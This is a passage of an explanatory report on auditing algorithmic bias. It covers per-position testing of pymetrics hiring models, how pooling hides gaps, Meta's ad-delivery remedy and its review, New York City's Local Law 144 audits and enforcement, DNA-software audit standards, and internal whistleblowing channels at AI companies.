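| Positions with enough data to test | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

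The pooled rates give Black applicants an impact ratio of 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also pooled the applications and found nothing that called for scrutiny. The problem appeared only when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, as US guidelines specify.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, because a few large gaps arise by chance. At first, 136 of the 772 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers then applied a stricter standard, designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags, and 82 remained. Perhaps four of those are false alarms. They point out that the original count of 136 may matter just as much to a regulator, which can choose to investigate a single employer.

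In the study, 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Several accounts, including the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, report the 26% as a share of applicants rather than applications.

Many of these people got a recommendation anyway. If the models had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have led to a recommendation. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications.

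Adverse impact looked worse for the combinations of race and gender that the 2020 audit had left out. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Part of the increase is probably arithmetic, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, and the test compares every other group with that rate.

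### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the model recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B. For the second, it recommends 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, and each gap is too large to attribute to chance. But if an auditor pools the two jobs, each group has 100 successful applications out of 200, and the resulting ratio of 1.0 hides both gaps.

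Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, described a similar case to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Bana called this "roughly the pattern we found", but complete reversals seem to have been less common than that suggests, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

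Pooling can also hide a large gap in one job among small gaps in others. If the first job above is pooled with four others that recommend 50% of both groups, the combined rates are 52% and 48%, and the ratio is 0.92. Grouping similar jobs does not solve the problem. Across management positions, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet 5 of the 34 positions showed adverse impact even after the correction.

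Testing each job separately makes the samples smaller, so gaps are harder to detect. If only 30 people from each group had applied for the first job above, the gap would not have been statistically significant. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data on race for the researchers to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Even a vendor that reports every position separately could therefore appear to have a clean record if most of its clients' jobs attract few applicants.

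### Why the earlier test missed it

The two studies are compatible, because a model can pass a test on past players and still do badly on the people who apply for a particular job. For example, a bank's graduate scheme attracts a narrower range of people than the pymetrics database contains, and the gap between Black and white players may be wider in that group. A model that barely passed, with a ratio of 0.81, would fail if its ratio dropped slightly. Some clients also had pymetrics customise the process, and Wilson and colleagues made no claims about customised models. Comparing each model's score on the original test with its results for real applicants, across the 82 positions, would show which explanation is right, but nobody has published that comparison.

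The games may contribute. One measures tolerance for risk by having players pop balloons. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), one of the researchers said that risk aversion looks very different for someone at the poverty line. The study did not test this idea.

pymetrics had the information to find the problem itself. Its process included checking released models against real applicants, and Wilson and colleagues describe this as continuous. It is not clear what those checks found, or whether the company changed any models because of them. The data agreement also gave pymetrics the right to start fixing problems before publication and to have the paper record its efforts, but the paper describes none. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial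 disparities’*, and Marketplace could not reach the company either.

### What the applications cannot settle

Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted both the positions with adverse impact and the people affected. At particular positions, however, they could have overstated adverse impact if the people who reported their race did better or worse than those who did not. The data also ends in 2022, so it is weak evidence about what Harver sells today, and other vendors that scan CVs may have different problems.

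Many of the applicants were outside the United States. Only 16% gave it as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule therefore has no legal force for many of the positions and is just a convenient benchmark.

Even in the United States, an employer could defend a gap by showing that the tool predicts job performance. The researchers had no data on performance, on whom the employers finally hired, or on how the same employers would have chosen without the tool. Stanford HAI's summary says that such tools "increase racial bias", but supporting that claim would require comparing the employers' choices with and without the tool.

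Bana has suggested that employers could fill part of this gap by letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores and seeing how they perform, HR Dive reports. If those the model would have rejected do as well as the others, the screen is shutting out good applicants. Few employers may volunteer for this, since they would have to spend time interviewing people with low scores.

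Employers do have a reason to look. Bana told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk. A judge has ruled that another vendor, Workday, can also count as an employer under federal discrimination law, but Dunham notes that this does not relieve its clients of liability. An employer that bought a tool because of its pooled results could therefore face a claim over bias in a single job that did not show up in those results. Bana had expected pymetrics to be an example of good practice. She told HR Dive that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

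### Rejection by many employers at once

When many employers use the same vendor, an applicant can also face the same obstacle repeatedly. The vendor pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days. In 42 cases it used the same model at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model would get the same score at both.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. At the average rejection rate of 42%, independent decisions would have left only about 3% (0.42⁴) without one. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none, but that group had only 522 people. Using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers also found that more applicants were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

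Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of those applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the shared vendor is responsible.

The earlier experimenters designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and some would do badly with ten unrelated employers because they suited none of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though not the finding of adverse impact.

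The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models would have recommended each of them, so nobody in the sample would have been rejected by every model. Real applicants apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, though. In a more realistic simulation, people had to make 25 applications to bring their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

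An ordinary bias audit would not detect this problem, because the people affected may not share a race or gender, and no single employer can see that the others have turned them down too.

### How Meta's advertisements became skewed

Meta's case concerns who gets to hear about an opportunity in the first place. An advertiser can ask Facebook to show a housing advertisement to men and women alike, and Facebook may still show it mostly to men. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how this happens. Each time a user could see an advertisement, Meta runs an automatic auction in which every competing advertisement gets a total value:

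total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose the bid is 10, the quality score is 0.1, and Meta predicts a 5% chance of a click from a woman and 3% from a man. The advertisement is worth 0.6 when the user is a woman and 0.4 when it is a man. If the best rival is worth 0.5, the woman sees the advertisement and the man does not, although the advertiser never mentioned gender.

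Starting in 2019, outsiders demonstrated the problem by buying pairs of advertisements with the same settings and comparing who saw them. Because the settings matched, any difference in audience had to come from the platform. The first of these audits found skews by gender and race, and later ones found skews in who saw advertisements for jobs and education.

In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance and changed some of its tools for choosing an ad's audience, but an outside audit found that the replacements were still biased. In 2022 the company reached a second settlement, with the US Department of Justice, which directly addressed how it delivered housing ads.

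### The remedy and its reviewer

Under the 2022 settlement, Meta built what it calls the Variance Reduction System. For each advertisement, the system compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the advertisements that the target audience saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. (Each showing is an "impression".) The settlement's "variance" is half the sum of the differences, and has nothing to do with variance in statistics:

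variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. Meta knows users' gender from their profiles but estimates their race from surname and postcode.

When the variance is high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. In the auction above, raising the bid for the man from 10 to 15 would lift the total value from 0.4 to 0.55, enough to beat the rival. The advertiser does not see these changes.

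The settlement also sets targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a given variance:

| Size of advertisement | Gender variance of 10% or less | Gender variance of 5% or less | Race variance of 10% or less | Race variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 impressions or more | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 impressions or more | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

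An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Meta gives Guidehouse a file listing each housing advertisement, its impressions by group and the variance Meta calculated. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets.

Guidehouse's check would catch a mistake in Meta's arithmetic but probably not in the counts, because Guidehouse has no access to the internal data and buys no test advertisements. If Meta had assigned many users to the wrong race, for example, Guidehouse's results would still match Meta's. Meta also adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy and does not say how much. In the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits, by contrast, the people doing the back-checks went to the plant and measured the pollution again.

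The targets leave gaps. They count impressions instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also give every advertisement equal weight, however many impressions it receives. The 81% target for race allows Meta to leave out 19% of advertisements. Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% of about 33,000 political advertisements accounted for 79% of all impressions, and they assumed that housing advertisements vary in size in a similar way. Meta could in theory meet the target while correcting only about a fifth of impressions. There is no evidence that it does this, but Guidehouse's check would not reveal it.

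### What a paired test found

Imana and colleagues tested the remedy as ordinary customers. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each copy for 24 hours and $20, and labelled only one copy in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. Meta requires the label for real housing advertisements, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They drew their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Meta does not report race to advertisers, so they chose Black people from some areas and white people from others, then used each advertisement's location figures to work out the race of the people who had seen it.

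The system met the settlement's requirements. Without it, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15. The variance for gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

The researchers could not see the eligible ratio that Meta used, so they estimated it from the average results of the advertisements with the system switched on. This is somewhat circular, because results always lie fairly close to their own average. But the estimate of 42% Black and 58% white was very close to the 43% and 57% they calculated from the number of people on their lists whom Meta had matched to accounts.

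Despite the improvement, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. For the hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown mainly to Black women, fewer people from both groups saw the advertisement in four of six pairs. Ethicists call this levelling down, because it reduces a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Guidehouse receives no information about costs, so its review could not have found this.

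Six pairs of advertisements for a hair product are weak evidence about housing advertisements. A housing advertisement might be skewed towards white users, and correcting it might show it to more Black users. The two copies in each pair also went to different people so that they would not compete with each other, so rival advertisers may have affected them differently. The drop in reach across all 36 pairs is stronger evidence than the breakdown by group.

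Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, dividing the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did. Most advertisers could not do this themselves because they do not know their audience's race, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes. Equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions, so the method might need further adjustment to meet the settlement's targets. The results still suggest that the extra cost comes from Meta's design and could be avoided without giving up fairness.

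### Job advertisements

Meta voluntarily extended its system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no label. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, but the results suggest that Meta applies the remedy much more weakly where it has no targets to meet.

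In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by gender in choosing which Dutch users saw job advertisements. Later that year France's Defender of Rights, an official ombudsman, found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements indirectly discriminated by sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, said it disagreed with the French decision. Neither body can force the company to change its system.

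### Who decides what to count

Honest reviewers with correct arithmetic could have missed what the later researchers found in both cases. Bommasani and colleagues got the same reassuring answer as pymetrics when they pooled the applications by vendor, but a different one when they counted by job. Imana and colleagues confirmed that Meta's system lowers the variance, but the result changed when they counted people instead of impressions.

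In both cases, others had chosen the unit and the measure before the reviewer started. Wilson and colleagues had agreed in advance not to question the company's measure of fairness, and Guidehouse took its formula from the settlement. Having a regulator choose and pay the auditor, as Raji and colleagues propose, would therefore have been enough only if the regulator had also chosen better units.

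Giving reviewers data detailed enough to regroup would help. The pymetrics records listed every application with its position, so the researchers could calculate and compare both results. Meta's file for Guidehouse contains impressions but not the number of people reached, so a reviewer could not have made the equivalent comparison.

The two independent studies also differ in how easily others can check them. Imana and colleagues published their data, and anyone with an advertising account can repeat their test. Bommasani and colleagues had access only until the end of 2025, could not share the records, and had to delete them afterwards. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from volunteering data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union does for very large online platforms.

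## New York City's bias audit law in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city council passed it in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. The city's rules set a formula for the audits and apply to every employer that uses certain hiring tools.

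### What the law requires

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. A tool can fall under the law if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone, but software that only transcribes an interview is not covered. The law covers jobs based in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there.

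The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool decides who moves forward, the ratios compare selection rates. If it produces scores, they compare "scoring rates", meaning the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. One of DCWP's invented examples is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Here are four of its 14 combined groups:

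| Group | Applicants | Share scoring above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 20 | 50% | 0.67 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The groups are so small that one more Asian woman above the median would raise her group's rate by eight percentage points. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and rate. In another of DCWP's examples, this exclusion would remove the only ratio below 0.8, which is for a group of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women among 2,571 applicants.

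Scoring rates can also miss bias caused by the employer's choice of cut-off. Two groups can score above the median at the same rate, but an employer that interviews only the highest scorers may still select far more people from one of them.

The audit data should come from real use of the tool, and the auditor may pool records from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" from another source, but the summary must explain where that data came from.

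The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit date, the data source, each group's size, rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it and explain how to ask for an alternative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, but DCWP's rule does not require the employer to provide an alternative.

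The law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, according to its text on intro.nyc, a site that tracks city legislation. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

An employer can break the law by skipping the audit, the summary or the notice, but not by using a tool that did badly in the audit. The employer in the culture-fit example could publish its ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Anyone who wanted to stop it would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law. Burrows calls civil rights law one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring, and says the Trump administration is attacking the part that deals with unequal results.

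### Who decides whether the law applies

The law applies only if the employer uses the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement.

An employer that based its decisions 40% on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a written test would need an audit, because the score has the most weight. An employer that used the same tool but gave the score and the interview 35% each would not. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

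For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered their own exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data. The law puts duties on employers but not on the vendors that build most of the tools, partly because many vendors are based outside the city's jurisdiction. Auditors therefore often need records from a company that doesn't have to provide them. The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

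The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some of the auditors known to work under the law declined. Some of the researchers had also commented on the city's draft rules, so they were not neutral observers. The interviews are good evidence of the problems auditors faced in the first six months, but they cannot show how many employers avoided the law.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to count the employers that complied. They had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

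The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs is exempt. An employer can also send its notices by email, where the students would not have seen them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

An employer might also audit its tool and decide that publishing the results is too risky. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, although the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. A discrimination case could cost much more, so an employer could save money by keeping a bad result secret.

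### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law by early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers had also overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published any.

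More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants did less than four-fifths as well as a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

This looks very different from the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The main reason may be what each study counted. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96²³). The ratios are not actually independent, and the two studies covered different sets of audits, but the figures are compatible. Some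 of the low ratios will be due to chance, because the combined groups are often small.

Neither figure describes hiring tools in general, because employers with good results have more reason to publish.

The audits also varied in quality. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the city defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

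Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make their source clear. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for invented applicants. Random scores would tend to be similar for every group, whether or not the tool's own scores were.

Pooling made many of the other audits hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. The law allows this, but readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the type of job either. A good pooled ratio can hide a large gap at one employer or in one job, as it did in the pymetrics records.

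### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. This affected 83% of the audits, and in several, the excluded applicants far outnumbered those counted.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x other applicants have no recorded race, then the group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

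s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, the lower limit applies when the tool rejected them all and the upper limit when it selected them all.

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the most successful group had a selection rate of 50%. The published impact ratio would be 0.90. If the race of another 50 applicants is unknown, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 30% (45 ÷ 150, if all 50 were Black and none were selected) or as high as 63% (95 ÷ 150, if all 50 were Black and all were selected). The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

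Under these assumptions, 70% of the ratios in audits that gave the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions are extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the example above, if Black people made up a fifth of the known applicants, ten of the 50 unknown applicants would be counted as Black. Even if the tool had rejected all ten, the ratio would be 0.82.

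These calculations show how far off a published ratio might be, but not how often published ratios are wrong. An auditor could narrow the range of possible ratios considerably by reporting how many applicants with unknown demographics the tool had selected. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any test.

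### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints from the public, and it received very few. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, counts two in two years. One reason may be that complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

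Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit or a notice. But an applicant who gets no notice will usually not know that the employer used a tool, and even one who knows cannot see how much weight the employer gave the tool's score.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

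The Comptroller called these violations potential, and DCWP might have rejected some of them after a full investigation. But a few borderline cases cannot explain the difference between one and 17. The 32 companies also came from academics' and campaigners' lists of employers with published audits. DCWP's review therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

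DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It would not commit to studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process to find violations without complaints, or fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

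Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells audits under the law, so it benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement. DCI also did all of the apparently duplicated audits in the study by Gerchick and colleagues. But DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives much the same account of the Comptroller's findings.

DCWP refused to look for violations proactively, although the Comptroller found that the law allows it to. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the agency no such power. Either way, an employer that ignored the law had little reason to fear enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

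The risk to employers has probably grown since then. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The alert advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But the agency has to divide its attention between the hiring law and its work on pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions.

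### Whether the law changed who gets hired

The law could help applicants in several ways. A bad audit result might embarrass an employer into changing its tool, or lead job seekers to apply elsewhere. Vendors might improve their models before an audit, as pymetrics says it does. Employers might also abandon a tool, which would help only if whatever replaced it was fairer.

None of the three studies measures these effects. Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors, and the other two teams examined what employers had published. The published ratios cover the tool's recommendations or scores, so they do not show whom the employers hired.

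Comparing audits over time does not solve this. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and there was little information about whether the tool had changed. A ratio that rose from 0.75 to 0.85 might reflect a better model, a different mix of jobs or a new set of employers in the pool.

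A stronger study would compare hiring in New York with hiring in similar places that have no such law. Suppose the share of Black applicants who get an interview rises from 20% to 24% at New York employers after July 2023, and from 20% to 23% at employers elsewhere. The law's estimated effect would then be about one percentage point, not four. But the researchers would need confidential hiring records and a way to know which employers use the tools. Wright and colleagues argue that the discretion the law allows prevents researchers from knowing whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

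New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a report on how algorithmic tools, including hiring tools, affect employees. If the study interpreted "employees" narrowly, it would leave out applicants whom a tool rejected, who are the people Local Law 144 most needs to protect.

### When an audit meets a weak standard

Clearer coverage and stricter enforcement would not be enough if audits could meet the rules without being informative. A study of DNA-matching software found this problem in a field where courts pay close attention to audits.

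Crime laboratories use the software when a sample is hard to interpret, often because it contains DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations fit the evidence. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it.

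Before using such a program on real cases, a laboratory must test how well it works with the laboratory's own equipment and staff. This internal audit should establish which kinds of sample give reliable results. If a laboratory has shown good results only for mixtures of up to four people, for example, a judge may refuse to admit a result from a mixture of five. US courts have excluded results on similar grounds.

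*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five public reports of these audits. The laboratories differed in size and used different versions of the software. The researchers compared each report with the formal requirements of ASB 018, a US standard from 2020, and then with the goals stated in the standard and its factsheet.

All five audits could be read as compliant, but they fell short of the standard's goals at every stage. Under the standard, auditors are meant to use the failures they observe to set limits on when a laboratory may use the software. These auditors avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They mostly tested the software and not the wider process, although an analyst's choices, such as the estimated number of contributors to a sample, can greatly affect the result. Their reports also left out details that an outsider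 would need to check the claims.

Jin and colleagues trace these problems to the wording of the standard. It leaves important terms undefined, and laboratories can follow its instructions to "address" or "consider" certain issues with little or no testing. It also treats parts of the audit as separate tasks, so a laboratory can measure errors without using the results to decide where the software is safe to use.

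A certificate of compliance can influence a trial. In one federal case, the court treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results. A judge who considers only compliance may never learn that the audit set no limits.

Five reports are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and the researchers had to interpret the standard's goals themselves. The study also examined accuracy, not differences between groups. Still, it suggests that New York could not fix its law just by asking auditors to "consider" more kinds of bias. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards name who is responsible for each step and set a minimum amount of testing. They also want people other than the intended users to help write standards, because users tend to prefer flexible ones. New York's rule specifies the arithmetic much more precisely than ASB 018 does, but it does not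 require anyone to draw a conclusion from the results.

### Other audit and bias-testing laws

Laws elsewhere impose different duties. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination, but it does not require an audit like New York's. Colorado has had rules against bias in insurers' algorithms since November 2023, also without requiring independent audits, as Groves and colleagues note. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires regular audits of very large online platforms, which cover compliance with the whole act rather than a single measure of bias. The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and puts most of the duties on developers, who must examine their data for possible bias before selling a tool. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing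 them until as late as December 2027.

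## Hotline records and surveys of staff

New York's enforcement agency relied on complaints but received few, partly because rejected applicants seldom know that an employer used an AI tool to assess them. The employer's staff and the engineers who built the tool do know, and an internal reporting channel lets them raise a problem without going to a regulator or a newspaper.

### From a report to a decision

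OpenAI has published its reporting rules in unusual detail. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff and contractors take a concern to a manager, the legal or personnel department, the Compliance team, or a hotline called the Integrity Line. The hotline accepts anonymous reports, and investigators can send questions back through it without learning who sent the report. Without those questions, an anonymous note that a model "is unfair to older people" would be of little use, because investigators couldn't find out which model and which test it referred to.

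For reports of misconduct, the process has five main steps:

1. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a suitable team. If the allegations are serious, it may also notify its Audit Committee.
3. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and judges whether anyone broke the law or company policy.
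4. The investigator agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager.
5. The person who reported the problem normally gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, including discrimination at work, the company may get in touch again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly. It includes dismissal and demotion, but also a pattern of isolating someone who spoke up.

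Concerns about biased models usually follow a different process. OpenAI lists "biased" outputs that could cause harm as an example of an AI safety concern, and encourages staff to discuss such concerns in the normal course of work first. If someone escalates one, Compliance reviews it with experts and can refer it to senior leaders or a safety committee of the board. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation.

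Suppose an engineer reports that a hiring model passes 50% of men and 40% of women. Compliance might close the case after finding that the responsible managers knew about the gap and chose to launch anyway. This is somewhat reasonable, because informed people can disagree about whether a gap is justified, but it may leave a bad decision in place. The engineer might get a formal investigation by arguing that the model breaks the law, which OpenAI treats as misconduct.

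AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a narrower channel, for reporting suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. Reports go to the officer in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Ordinary bias would presumably fall under other policies, which Anthropic had not published.

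AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies. It had criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for giving the legal team control, because company lawyers have a duty to the company and not to the person reporting. The 2026 version gives Compliance the central role. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that OpenAI significantly or partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. AIWI still sees no way to appeal against an outcome and no clear guarantee that Compliance is independent of executives.

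Investigators also need to understand the technology. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, recommends including AI experts on the team. It also suggests explaining to the person who raised the concern why a proposed fix may not be feasible. A prompt, reasoned reply makes a frustrated employee less likely to go to a regulator.

### What insiders can see

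An outsider who finds a gap in a model's results often has to guess the cause, but staff may know which pictures a filter removed from the training data, or that a manager cancelled a comparison between groups to meet a launch date. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing suits AI for this reason. The systems are hard to interpret, trade secrecy and copyright can block disclosure, and whistleblowers have already proved valuable against other corporate wrongdoing where insiders know far more than regulators.

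For example, anyone on the team that built the hospital algorithm could have known that it predicted costs. A colleague who also knew that the health system spent less on Black patients could have objected before release.

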